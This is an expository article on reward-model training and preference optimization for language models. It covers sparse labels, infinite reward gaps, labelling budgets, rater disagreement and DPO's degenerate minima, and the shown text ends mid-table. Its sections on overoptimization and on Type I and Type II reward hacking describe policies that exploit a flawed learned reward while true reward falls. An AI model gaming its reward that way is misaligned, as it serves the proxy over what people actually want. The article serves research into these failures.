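Calibration is easy to test even with one label per pair. A developer can group held-out pairs by predicted probability and count how often labellers chose the response the model rated higher. When Anthropic ran this check for its 2022 assistant, the reward models trained only on helpfulness data were well calibrated, and those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident. So training on separable labels doesn't have to cause overconfidence if it stops early enough.

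### Test loss after the first epoch

InstructGPT's reward model overfitted after a single epoch, or pass through the training data, and developers have often stopped there since.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, reproduced the effect under controlled conditions. They took response pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, scored the responses with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, and used the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the scores into labels that replaced the human ones. They then fitted reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters to those labels by maximum likelihood. The test loss began to rise after one or two epochs. Since the labels came from the Bradley-Terry formula, the result cannot be explained by people's preferences not following that formula.

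A rising test loss can mean that the rankings are getting worse, that the gaps are growing too wide, or both. Zhu and colleagues trace the problem to pairs with very few labels, and prove that these can ruin the fit even in a large dataset. In their example, the first of three responses has a true reward of 1 and the other two have 0. Each of the n labels has a 1/n chance of comparing the first response with the third, and otherwise compares the first with the second. When n is large, there is about a 37% chance that exactly one label compares the first with the third, and that label favours the wrong response 27% of the time. So there is roughly a 10% chance that the best fit puts the third response infinitely far above the first, which makes the expected loss on new labels unbounded.

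They also show why a short training run avoids this. If all scores start equal, then after one step of gradient descent the gap between responses a and b is

$$\hat r(a)-\hat r(b) = \alpha\big[(\text{wins}-\text{losses})_a-(\text{wins}-\text{losses})_b\big],$$

where α depends on the step size. Suppose the first response wins 731 of 1,000 comparisons with the second and loses its only comparison with the third. Its wins exceed its losses by 461, and the third response's exceed its losses by 1. The first response stays on top by 460α, and the misleading label does little harm.

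However, the gap between the first and second responses is 923α, about twice as wide, even though both true gaps are 1. Scores from a short run are finite, but their size depends on the step size and the number of comparisons as well as the raters' preferences.

Training a language model for one epoch takes hundreds of steps, but each preference pair contributes to only one of them. With InstructGPT's shuffled rankings, though, the model trained on the same response up to eight times in one epoch, because a response ranked among nine appears in eight pairs. This suggests that the number of times a model trains on each response matters more than the number of epochs.

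### Where the gaps grow inside the network

A reward model first turns the prompt and response into a hidden state h, a list of a few thousand numbers. Its output layer, with weights W, then converts the hidden state into a score. The reward gap is

$$\Delta r = \|W\|\cdot\|h_w-h_l\|\cdot\cos\psi,$$

where h<sub>w</sub> and h<sub>l</sub> are the hidden states of the winner and the loser, and ψ is the angle between W and the difference h<sub>w</sub> − h<sub>l</sub>. The gap can widen because W gets longer, because the hidden states move apart, or because their difference lines up better with W.

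Hong and colleagues measured these quantities in six Llama and Qwen models, each trained with four random seeds. The responses came from 17 language models, and an existing reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the labels in place of people. The length of W stayed close to its starting value of 1. In the two 3-billion-parameter models they tracked over time, the average distance between winner and loser hidden states grew throughout training. The distances also became more spread out, with a growing tail of very large ones.

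W barely changes because its gradient stays small. The gradient's size is σ(−Δr) times the distance between the winner's and loser's hidden states. That distance is small early in training, and σ(−Δr) is small later. The gaps widen mostly because the rest of the network moves the winner's hidden state along W and the loser's in the opposite direction.

Hong and colleagues argue that the uneven lengths of the hidden states make reward models generalise poorly, and they tested this by changing the loss. The results below are for their smallest Llama model. Kendall's tau compares the model's ranking of four responses with ArmoRM's, where 1 means full agreement and 0 means no relation.

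| Loss | Accuracy on familiar prompts and response models | Kendall's tau on new prompts and response models |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Bradley-Terry | 81.3% | 0.507 |
| Extra terms that push scores further apart | 80.3% | 0.494 |
| Scores divided by their overall size | 77.9% | 0.449 |
| Penalty on the average score in a batch | 81.3% | 0.521 |

Pushing the scores further apart did some harm, as expected from the argument, and the batch penalty helped a little. But dividing out the size of the scores did the most harm, so their size appears to carry useful information.

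The batch penalty also doesn't give separable labels a finite best fit. It penalizes the square of the average score in each batch, and a winner at +100 and a loser at −100 average to zero. Any improvement from the penalty must come from some other effect, perhaps making the hidden states more even.

In a larger test, Hong and colleagues compared a published 8-billion-parameter reward model with their own versions on RM-Bench, a benchmark of preference pairs. The strongest penalty raised accuracy on the hard pairs, in which the two responses differ only subtly, from 47.8% to 55.7%. It lowered accuracy on the easy pairs from 88.4% to 81.9%, and overall accuracy stayed at 70%.

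They describe the growing gaps between scores as overconfidence, by analogy with earlier work on classifiers. These experiments can't confirm this, because accuracy and Kendall's tau depend only on the order of the scores. Both would be the same for a calibrated model and for one with every gap ten times too wide.

### Why some gaps grow faster than others

The distance between hidden states also affects how quickly each gap grows. In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026) split the size of the Bradley-Terry gradient for a pair into the prediction error, 1 − σ(Δr), and the distance between the two hidden states. For the output layer, the gradient's size equals the product of these two factors. For the rest of the network, the product gives only an upper limit, and only if the network responds smoothly enough to changes in its parameters.

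Measurements support the approximation. In Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the distance between a pair's hidden states had a correlation of 0.93 with the size of the gradient of the reward gap. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the correlation was 0.68 at the start of training and 0.93 after some training. Among pairs with nearly the same prediction error, those with more distant hidden states still had larger gradients.

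Pairs whose hidden states are close together often differ by a subtle mistake. One prompt in RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, asks for a program that finds a number's largest prime factor. The two answers are the same program, except that the correct one checks whether each divisor j is prime and the wrong one checks the original number n. A rater who reads code would have no doubt about which is better, but the pair produces a weak gradient because the hidden states are so similar. A refusal paired with a harmful answer produces a strong gradient because the two differ in almost every word.

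In the single-pair calculation, if the hidden states stay fixed and only the output layer trains, two texts whose hidden states are a distance D apart have a score gap of about log(D²t) after a long training time t. A pair ten times as far apart has a gap about 4.6 wider, even if raters are equally certain about both pairs. In a model stopped early, a wide gap may therefore partly reflect how different the two texts are.

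Xie and colleagues tried to correct the imbalance by dividing each pair's loss by its distance relative to a running average. They trained both base models on two datasets of 80,000 pairs for one epoch each. RewardBench accuracy rose in all four comparisons, by 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points on average and by 3.3 to 7.6 points on reasoning. Gains were similar with five random seeds and 40,000 pairs, at 1.5 points on average (±0.6) and 5.2 on reasoning (±2.1).

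These gains are in ranking accuracy, and the best fit is still infinite. The correction multiplies each pair's loss by a positive number, so widening a score gap in the winner's favour still lowers the loss. It changes how quickly different gaps grow, and therefore how wide each one is when training stops.

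## Whether more labels per pair would cure the problem

In a score table, a pair with one label always gets an infinite gap. A reward model can avoid this without more labels per pair if it learns from similar pairs. For example, a hospital sees only once whether each patient recovers, but logistic regression can still estimate the chance of recovery from many similar patients.

### A single label is noisy but unbiased

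Let z be 1 if the rater chooses the first response and 0 otherwise. If a share p of raters would choose it, z averages p. The expected loss at a reward gap g is therefore

$$-p\log\sigma(g)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-g),$$

which is lowest when σ(g) = p. The loss is linear in z, so replacing one vote with the average of five makes the target less noisy but leaves the expected loss unchanged. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, prove this for any label that averages p, including graded ones such as "slightly better". With unlimited pairs, single votes and exact probabilities would lead to the same best fit.

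Real datasets are finite, and a large network can tell their pairs apart. Suppose ten Reddit posts each have a short summary and a detailed one, a different rater labels each pair, and seven of the ten raters prefer the detailed summary. If a model must give all ten pairs the same reward gap, its best fit is a gap of 0.85, which corresponds to a 0.7 probability that the detailed summary is preferred and an average loss of 0.61. The fit would be the same if ten raters had judged one pair and split the same way. A model that can give each pair its own gap can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero by pushing seven gaps toward plus infinity and three toward minus infinity.

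A neural network lies somewhere between these extremes. A simple example is a linear model with one shared weight on being detailed, plus a private weight for each pair on some phrase that only one of its two summaries contains. Its eleven weights can separate the ten labels. If all weights start at zero, the first step of gradient descent moves the shared weight four times as far as any private one, because seven labels favour the more detailed summary and three favour the other. The shared weight soon passes 0.8, which gives the detailed summary in a new pair a probability of about 0.7. But the private weights keep growing until they outweigh the shared weight on the three exceptions, and the shared weight then grows too. Once the gaps on the training pairs reach 4 to 5, the probability for a new pair is nearly 0.9, and it tends to 1 if training continues indefinitely.

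Sparse labels therefore do this damage only if the model can fit each pair separately and trains long enough to do so. Three labels per pair would reduce the damage without removing it. With a preference probability of 0.7, three raters are unanimous 37% of the time, so a tabular model would still fit an infinite reward gap to nearly four of the ten pairs.

Sun and colleagues prove that one label per pair can be enough for a suitably restricted neural network. They limit the size and number of its weights, and assume that the true reward varies smoothly with the response's embedding, the list of numbers a language model uses to represent a text. If training gets close enough to the lowest possible loss, the predicted probabilities converge on the true ones as the number of pairs grows.

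This guarantee is weak for embeddings of realistic size. The main term of the error bound shrinks as n<sup>−a/(a+d)</sup>, where n is the number of pairs, d is the number of embedding dimensions, and a depends on how smooth the reward is and how rarely preferences are nearly certain. With a = 4 and d = 2,048, using 100 times as many pairs lowers this term by about 1%. The actual error may fall much faster than the bound.

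Wide gaps are also hard to estimate even when the probabilities are accurate. An error of 0.01 changes the gap by about 0.04 when the probability is near 0.5, but by about 1 when it is near 0.99. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend comparing responses that are fairly close in reward.

### New pairs or repeated labels

Suppose a developer can afford B labels and wants to know how often raters prefer detailed summaries. The preference probability averages μ and varies between pairs with variance τ². With k labels on each of B/k pairs, the variance of the estimated average is

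$$\frac{\mu(1-\mu)+(k-1)\tau^2}{B}.$$

For a fixed total number of labels, one label per pair gives the smallest variance. If μ is 0.7 and τ is 0.2, three labels per pair raise the variance by 38%, because the labels cover only a third as many pairs. Repeated labels are more useful for estimating the preference on a particular pair, for example in a test set, or for limiting what a flexible model can memorise.

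*Understanding Uncertainty Sampling via Equivalent Loss* (2023) describes this trade-off for supervised learning in general. If the number of items is fixed, averaging several labels per item reduces the part of the error bound that comes from label noise. If the labeling budget is fixed, more labels per item means fewer distinct items, so averaging helps only if its benefit outweighs the loss of variety.

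Sun and colleagues varied the number and accuracy of preference labels separately, using existing reward models as simulated raters. They trained small models on embeddings of responses to prompts from Anthropic's data, then used each one to pick the best of 500 new responses. In one test, they kept the number of labels at 40,000 and varied the share that contradicted the simulated rater's scores from 5% to 38%. In another, they kept that share constant and varied the number of labels from 5,000 to 40,000.

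One set of experiments compared Bradley-Terry models with classifiers that look at one response at a time and predict whether it won. Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, but the classifiers' performance fell less as errors increased. Classifiers did better at every dataset size tested. These experiments can't settle whether repeated labels would make the gaps between reward scores more accurate, because no pair received several labels and the test was to pick the best of 500 responses, which depends only on their ranking.

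Developers can also make labels more reliable by choosing different pairs. In an example from Sun and colleagues where the rewards for responses to a prompt are normally distributed, about 67% of labels favour the better response when the standard deviation is 1, and 78% when it is 2. They also tried comparing responses to different prompts, which usually differ more in reward. This helped most when the two responses to each prompt were of similar quality. But their raters were simulated and scored every response on one scale, whereas a person may find it hard to say whether a good poem is better than a mediocre answer about tax. Some of the labels from cross-prompt comparisons also go towards learning which prompts get higher scores, which doesn't affect the best policy.

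Other preference studies look at neighbouring choices:

- *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) found it better to label pairs with small predicted gaps, and to spend more of the budget in early rounds of training. Its raters were simulated, and it ignored the extra time people may need for close calls.
- *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) recommends choosing the winner from more candidates when human labels are scarce, and from fewer when labels are cheap.
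- *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that test sets with more responses per prompt were better at predicting best-of-N results for the same number of comparisons, although the benefit soon levelled off. For policies trained with PPO, there was no significant advantage.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that an 8-billion-parameter reward model beat the previous best open model, which had 70 billion parameters. The smaller model was trained on 290,000 carefully curated pairs, 1.8% of a larger curated set. Careful checking clearly helped, but the result does not isolate the effect of asking more people about each pair.

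Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021) ran a more direct test in supervised learning. In *Clean or Annotate*, they used 12,000 labels either to label 12,000 examples once or to label 4,000 examples three times and take the majority vote. Single labels gave better results every time, across four language tasks and three models. For detecting offensive language, the average score was 81.5 with single labels and 80.4 with majority votes. For judging whether one sentence follows from another, it was 58.7 with single labels and 56.9 with majority votes.

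They then tried labelling 10,000 examples once and using the other 2,000 labels to label the 1,000 that looked most doubtful two more times each. Choosing the examples with the largest training loss gave averages of 81.6 and 59.1 on the same two tasks, slightly better than labelling every example only once.

*Clean or Annotate* measured task performance, not calibration. A majority vote also discards the disagreement among labels that would have kept the fitted reward gap finite, so the disadvantage of repeated labels might be smaller if the model trained on every vote.

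Noisier labels strengthen the case for repeats. *ActiveLab* (2023), which also studied classification, found relabelling vital once more than about 20% of labels were wrong. Preference data are close to that level. By the rough calculation from agreement rates, about 17% of labels go against the majority at 72% agreement, and about 24% at 63%. The comparison in *ActiveLab* doesn't fully isolate the effect of relabelling, because the version that could relabel also used a different rule for choosing examples.

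Extra labels can limit the reward gap between two responses only if the loss includes them. When Wang and colleagues filtered HelpSteer2-Preference, they dropped 10% of pairs because annotators disagreed widely and another 22% because the average preference was zero. They reduced the votes on each remaining pair to a single winner, so the best-fitting gap in a tabular model, which gives each response its own score, was still infinite.

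### Graded labels

Asking one rater how much better a response is may be cheaper than asking several raters which response they prefer. Liu and colleagues convert each answer to a number between 0 and 1 and use it as z in the loss. If "slightly better" becomes 0.8, the reward gap that minimizes the loss on that pair alone is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. But "better" still becomes 1, which makes the best gap infinite.

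The method is unbiased only if the percentages assigned to the labels are right on average. Liu and colleagues suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response. If the true share is 60%, the fitted reward gap is 1.10 when it should be 0.41. They report that for Llama 3, Meta collected four levels of preference but treated the top two as equal and dropped the rest.

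To test the approach, they used a 27-billion-parameter reward model to assign a probability to each of about 80,000 pairs. They turned these probabilities into labels with two, three or five levels, keeping the labels correct on average, and then trained two small models on each version, with five runs per setting.

| Training label | RewardBench accuracy, Llama 1B | RewardBench accuracy, Gemma 2B | Held-out loss, Llama | Held-out loss, Gemma |
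|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win or loss | 76.7% | 82.4% | 0.5736 | 0.5709 |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% | 0.5715 | 0.5704 |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% | 0.5714 | 0.5704 |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% | 0.5711 | 0.5698 |

On held-out pairs like those in training, single wins and losses gave almost the same loss, measured against the large model's probabilities, as exact probabilities did, as expected from the unbiasedness argument. Graded labels helped much more on RewardBench, whose pairs come from other sources. Human grades may help less than these simulated ones, which were unbiased by construction.

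A second experiment varied the share of ties among 32,768 training pairs. With no ties, Gemma ranked 93.6% of held-out pairs correctly, but its loss was 6.48, far above the 0.69 expected from guessing. With 25% ties, its accuracy was 94.7% and its loss was 0.60. Llama's loss fell from 1.04 to 0.33 with the same change. A tie adds to the loss whenever the model scores the two responses far apart, and because the network shares weights across pairs, this also limits the gaps on other pairs. But ties don't guarantee a finite fit. If the model can score tied responses equally and every other winner above its loser, the data are still quasi-completely separated.

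HelpSteer2-Preference includes human ratings of preference strength, m, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better". Wang and colleagues tried two ways of adding these ratings to the loss in a 70-billion-parameter model. In the table, Δr is the winner's score minus the loser's, and the last column covers models first trained to predict helpfulness ratings.

| Loss for one pair | RewardBench score | Score after training on helpfulness ratings |
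|---|---|---|
| Standard: −log σ(Δr) | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin: −log σ(Δr − m) | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled: −m log σ(Δr) | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The scaled loss ranked responses best, but all three losses keep falling as Δr grows, so no finite gap minimizes any of them on a single pair. A model trained to predict the helpfulness ratings themselves has a finite target, because the squared error rises again if the prediction overshoots. That model scored 93.0 on its own, about as well as the scaled Bradley-Terry model trained from scratch. Absolute ratings therefore avoid the infinite gap with little or no drop in accuracy here, although they need a different kind of data.

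*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) keeps ordinary win-or-loss labels but changes the model's output to a probability distribution over the scores 1 to 9 for each response. The preference probability is the chance that a score drawn for the winner exceeds one drawn for the loser. The average scores can differ by at most 8, but the loss is still lowest when the winner is certain to score higher, so a single label can still make the model overconfident.

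Replacing this loss with the Bradley-Terry loss in the same 32-billion-parameter model lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. The model trained with the original loss had an average calibration error of 10.6%, which fell to 5.2% with extra labels marking responses as good, normal or bad. It was compared with the general-purpose Qwen model, which had an error of 26.7%, so these figures don't show an improvement in calibration over Bradley-Terry training.

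### Slips and lasting disagreement

Raters sometimes choose a response they would reject on another day, and different raters sometimes want different things. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) models the inconsistency by adding Bradley-Terry noise to each answer, and the disagreement by giving each rater a separate reward function.

Suppose 60% of raters have a reward gap of 3 in favour of a detailed summary and 40% have a gap of 3 against it. A randomly chosen rater prefers the detailed summary with probability 0.59. The probability would be the same if every rater were almost indifferent, with a gap of 0.37 in its favour. Asking more people about this pair would show that it is contested, but not why, because the votes would split the same way in both cases. Asking the same people again would help, because they would repeat their choice 91% of the time if the groups really differed and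 52% if everyone were nearly indifferent. Tracking each rater's choices across many pairs could also reveal the groups. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) similarly uses raters' inconsistency to check whether their recorded preferences are genuine.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether training on every vote teaches a reward model which pairs are contested. They trained 8-billion-parameter models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, using either majority choices or all individual votes. On MultiPref pairs where raters largely agreed, the model trained on majority choices gave its preferred response an average probability of 0.79, compared with 0.67 for the model trained on all votes. Using all the votes made the model less confident overall, but both kinds of model gave contested pairs reward gaps similar to those on high-agreement pairs. Models that predicted a distribution of rewards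 were better at distinguishing contested pairs from high-agreement ones. They scored 0.16 higher on this task than standard reward models, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Even with unlimited labels, one score per response cannot represent every pattern of disagreement. Suppose three equally large groups rank three responses as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two thirds of raters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same finite score, so it wrongly predicts an even split on every pair.

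Even when a single score fits the overall vote, it does not show who voted which way. In the 60–40 example, a gap of 0.37 suggests that the choice of summary matters little, although nearly every rater cares about it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) treats whether to preserve such disagreement or average it out as a design decision that depends on the role developers want raters' judgements to play.

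## How inflated reward gaps distort the trained policy

The best policy under the KL-penalised objective multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β). With β = 0.5, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds between two responses by about 7, and a gap of 5 multiplies them by about 22,000. Gaps that are too wide therefore move the policy too far from the reference. The harm depends mainly on whether all the gaps are too wide by the same factor.

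### Uniform and uneven inflation

Rewards enter the formula only through the ratio r/β, so multiplying every reward by c has the same effect as dividing β by c. If a reward model's gaps are all five times too wide, a developer who wanted a β of 0.1 can use 0.5 and get exactly the intended policy. Developers don't need to know the factor, because they usually choose β by trying several values. For DPO, Fisch and colleagues tried seven values, from 0.01 to 100.

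Tuning β cannot correct uneven inflation because the same β applies to every response. Suppose two prompts each have two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy, with a true reward gap of 1 between them. The reward model gives the first pair a gap of 1 and the second a gap of 5.

| β | Probability of the better response, first prompt | Probability of the better response, second prompt |
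|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 99.3% |
| 5 | 55% | 73% |

To get the policy that the true rewards give at a β of 1, the developer would have to use a β of 1 for the first prompt and 5 for the second, so no single β works for both.

When the inflated gaps all favour the better response, the policy does too, and the main harm is that its responses become less varied. The harm is greater when the widest gaps favour the wrong response, which can easily happen when the pairs with the fewest labels get the widest gaps.

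### One bad label against a thousand good ones

Zhu and colleagues explain overfitting with an example that also shows how a rare label can mislead the policy. It is a three-armed bandit, a choice among three options with unknown rewards. Here the options are three responses to one prompt, worth 1, 0 and 0. Suppose raters compare the first response with the second 1,000 times, and with the third only once.

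The 1,000 labels put the gap between the first two responses close to its true value. The third response's score depends entirely on its one label:

- With probability 0.73 it loses, and its fitted score is minus infinity. The policy never writes it, which does no harm because it is worthless.
- With probability 0.27 it wins, and its fitted score is plus infinity. The policy then always writes it, at any finite β, provided the reference policy had some chance of doing so.

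In the second case the true reward falls to 0. A policy that picked among the three responses at random would have averaged 0.33.

Zhu and colleagues prove that if the third response gets one label on average, the loss on new labels is arbitrarily high with probability at least 0.09. As a corollary, with the same probability, a policy that picks the response with the highest fitted score gets a reward at least 1 below that of the best response, a gap equal to the full range of rewards in the problem.

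Zhu and colleagues state that maximum likelihood converges on the true rewards as the dataset grows, provided each pair keeps a fixed share of the labels. More labels don't help in their example because the rare pair's share of n labels is 1/n, so it never accumulates more than a few. Preference datasets grow in a similar way, because developers mostly add new pairs and seldom relabel old ones.

More responses make the problem worse. If 20 worthless responses each had an independent 10% chance of a lucky win like this, at least one would get it 88% of the time.

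Strictly, the corollary describes a policy trained without a KL penalty. Such a policy always produces the highest-scoring response. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls this preference collapse because the policy does not reflect what the minority of raters prefer. An infinite reward gap has the same effect even with the penalty.

### Overoptimization

Real reward models stop training with finite scores, and then the damage appears gradually. Suppose the third response has won its only label and training stops with fitted scores of 1, 0 and 2. The reference policy writes the first response 10% of the time, the second 89.9% and the third 0.1%. The exact solution then gives the following policies:

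| β | KL divergence from the reference | Learned reward | True reward | Share of the third response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.6% |
| 1/2 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 3% |
| 1/3 | 1.35 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 12% |
| 1/4 | 2.66 | 1.22 | 0.58 | 32% |
| 1/5 | 4.17 | 1.56 | 0.39 | 58% |
| 1/8 | 6.61 | 1.97 | 0.03 | 97% |

As β falls, the learned reward rises throughout. The true reward also rises at first, because the first response displaces the second while the third is still too rare to matter. But the third response's weight grows as exp(2/β), while the first's grows as exp(1/β), so the third eventually becomes the most likely.

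Overoptimization occurs when the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured it in language models in 2022. They used a large reward model in place of human raters so that they could calculate the "true" reward throughout training. This reward rose while the policy was close to the reference policy, then fell.

Zhu and colleagues reproduced the pattern in two experiments. The first was a simulation with 60 labels and 10 or 20 possible responses, run with a single random seed. In the second, they used PPO to train a 125-million-parameter language model against reward models fitted to simulated labels. A 6-billion-parameter model produced those labels and also supplied the true reward, which began to fall within a few thousand steps.

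Overoptimization occurred even though each reward model was the version with the lowest validation loss, so stopping reward-model training early did not prevent it. However, the KL penalty was weak, with a coefficient of 0.001, and a stronger one might have delayed the fall in true reward. A repeat of the experiment on Reddit summaries compared ordinary maximum likelihood with iterative data smoothing, the paper's method of softening the labels during training. The two kinds of reward model differed only slightly in test loss and accuracy, but the policies trained on them differed considerably in true reward. A reward model with a small average error on held-out pairs can therefore still have errors that matter a good deal once a policy is trained to maximize its scores.

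Such errors may have causes other than sparse labels. Zhu and colleagues attribute them to variance in the preference labels, but allow that bias in the labels may also contribute. If raters consistently favour longer summaries, for instance, collecting more labels per pair would make the reward model more confident in that mistaken preference.

In 2024, Rafailov and other colleagues reported that the problem persists without a separate reward model. As they moved away from the reference policy, policies trained with DPO and related methods deteriorated in much the same way, often before the end of the first epoch.

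The KL penalty is part of the problem because it does little to stop rare responses from becoming common. With a β of 0.1, a response becomes 1,000 times as likely if its reward is only 0.69 higher than that of a response whose probability stays the same. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, recommends a chi-squared penalty instead and cites a proof that training with it is robust to overoptimization, unlike standard DPO. This penalty grows with the probability ratio rather than its logarithm. When it is added to the KL penalty, the same thousandfold increase requires a reward advantage of about 100. The guarantee depends on where the preference data come from, however, as the next result shows.

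### Two kinds of reward hacking

So far the damage has come from one bad response that looks good. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, point out that chance can also make a good response look bad. They distinguish two types of reward hacking, a general term for doing well on a learned reward but badly on the true one:

- In Type I, a poor response with few labels appears better than it is, and the policy learns to write it.
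- In Type II, a good response with few labels appears worse than it is, and the policy stops writing it even if the reference policy already wrote it often.

DPO and several of its variants provably suffer from both types. For each type, there is a three-response problem in which the trained policy falls short of the best available policy with probability at least 1/(e(1 + e)), or about 0.099. The shortfall is more than 0.15 for Type I and more than 0.1 for Type II, on a reward scale from 0 to 1. In the three-armed bandit, the chance that the rare pair gets exactly one label and the worse response wins it approaches the same value as the dataset grows.

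Unlike the bandit argument, these proofs work with finite scores. Each response's probability is proportional to exp(θ), with θ between 0 and 1, so no response can be more than e (about 2.7) times as likely as another.

A policy can go wrong even under that limit. Suppose responses A and B are each worth 1, and C is worth 0. Raters have compared A with B many times and split evenly, and C has won its only comparison, against A. DPO lowers its loss by raising C's probability and lowering A's. B's probability must fall with A's, because otherwise the policy would no longer fit the even split between A and B. If the reference policy writes all three equally often, training ends with θ equal to 1 for C and 0 for the others, at every positive β. The trained policy writes C 58% of the time and earns an average true reward of 0.42, down from 0.67 before training. The best policy within the limit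 would have earned 0.84.

Reversing the values gives an example of Type II. C is worth 1, A and B are worth 0, and the reference policy, which produces C 58% of the time, is already the best one available. If C loses its one comparison, training cuts its share to 16%, and the average true reward falls from 0.58 to 0.16.

The trained policies in these examples have KL divergences of only 0.12 and 0.38 from the reference policy, so Rashidinejad and Tian conclude that staying close to the reference does not protect against reward hacking. The chi-squared method also fails, for β up to 1/3 in Type I and up to 1 in Type II. They explain that this doesn't contradict the method's guarantee, which applies when the labelled responses came from the reference policy. But developers often train on public datasets whose responses came from other models.

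Keeping scores finite is not enough, because a rarely compared response can still get a reward gap far wider than the evidence supports, even when every gap is tightly limited.

### When a preference looks certain to DPO

In DPO, the reward is a ratio of probabilities, so an infinite reward gap makes one of the probabilities zero. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, introduced the usual argument, and *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) sets out its steps. Suppose every rater prefers y<sup>w</sup> to y<sup>l</sup>, so the preference probability is 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, only an infinite reward gap gives that probability. The best policy then satisfies

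$$\frac{\pi^*(y^l\mid x)}{\pi^*(y^w\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^w\mid x)}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{r(x,y^w)-r(x,y^l)}{\beta}\right) = 0.$$

An infinite reward gap stays infinite when divided by the KL penalty coefficient β, so the trained policy gives the losing response zero probability however large β is.

Few real preferences are completely certain, but DPO fits a preference with a single label as if it were. If 60% of raters prefer the first response, there is a 40% chance that the label favors the second, and the best fit then assigns zero probability to the response most raters prefer.

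The argument is usually directed at DPO, although reward-model training has the same infinite best fit. According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues were concerned that dropping the learned reward function also removes an important source of regularisation. In ordinary RLHF, developers stop training the reward model while its scores are finite. The KL penalty is then weighed against fixed, finite rewards, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference.

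DPO has no such second stage. Its β determines how far probabilities must move to produce a given reward gap, but doesn't limit the gap. A gap of 5 reduces a pair's loss to 0.007. To reach it, the policy must change the odds between the two responses, relative to the reference, by a factor of e<sup>50</sup> if β is 0.1, or e<sup>5</sup> if β is 1. A larger β can keep the policy closer to the reference over a fixed number of training steps, but at any β the loss keeps falling toward zero as the gap widens.

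This concern led to identity preference optimization (IPO), whose loss gives each pair a finite target. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) describes IPO as a response to overfitting in both DPO and RLHF.

### Policies with zero loss that avoid the preferred response

The Azar argument is about what happens to the losing response. DPO doesn't require the probability removed from that response to go to the winner.

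Fisch and colleagues analyse a simplified case in which no response appears in more than one pair and the policy has a separate parameter for each response. They prove (Proposition 1) that at every global minimum of the DPO loss, the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's, relative to the reference, is infinite for every labelled pair. This holds for any positive β, for the same reason that a score table fitted to separate pairs has infinite gaps.

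Corollary 1 describes all the policies that satisfy this condition. If the reference policy gives every response some probability, a policy is a global minimum exactly when it gives some probability to every winner and none to any response that lost a comparison. The winners' probabilities can be arbitrarily small, and the rest can go to responses that aren't in the dataset.

Take three responses to the beach post from the Reddit data: a summary that won its comparison, one that lost, and a third that no rater saw. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and β is 0.1.

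| Policy | Winner | Loser | Unlabelled response | Implicit reward gap | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Mostly writes the winner | 0.899 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| Mostly writes the unlabelled response | 0.001 | 10<sup>−12</sup> | 0.999 | 2.07 | 0.12 |
| Never writes the loser | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | infinite | 0 |
| Never writes the loser, almost never the winner | 0.001 | 0 | 0.999 | infinite | 0 |

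The policy in the last row is a global minimum of the loss, even though it writes the rater's preferred summary only once in a thousand attempts. The third policy also has a lower loss than the second, although most people would choose the second.

The problem comes from the unlabelled response, which no label compares with the other two. Its reward relative to the winner is therefore undetermined, like the gap between unconnected groups in a score table. Under the last policy, the unlabelled response's implicit reward is only 0.84 higher than the winner's, but at a β of 0.1 that is enough to make it 999 times as likely as the winner.

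A separate reward model would also have to estimate the unlabelled response's score from its text, and could be badly wrong. But once that score is fixed, the KL-penalised objective has a single best policy. The DPO loss has many minima, and which one the policy reaches depends on the starting point, the network and the training procedure.

### Where the probability goes in a bag-of-words model

The corollary identifies the policies with the lowest loss, but not which one training reaches. Fisch and colleagues answer that question for a bag-of-words model, a much simpler policy that gives each word a weight and draws every word of the response independently, with probability proportional to the exponential of its weight.

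Gradient descent on a single pair raises the weights of words that are more frequent in the winner, lowers those of words more frequent in the loser, and leaves the weights of equally frequent words alone. If all weights start at zero, the weight of word i after t steps is

$$\theta_i = \tau(t)\,\Delta_i,$$

where Δ<sub>i</sub> is the word's count in the winner minus its count in the loser, and τ grows as training continues.

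Suppose the vocabulary has three words, each response uses two of them, and a rater prefers "bring water" to "bring shoes". The weight of "water" rises, the weight of "shoes" falls, and the weight of "bring" stays at zero.

| τ | Reward gap at β = 0.1 | "bring water" | "bring shoes" | "water water" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
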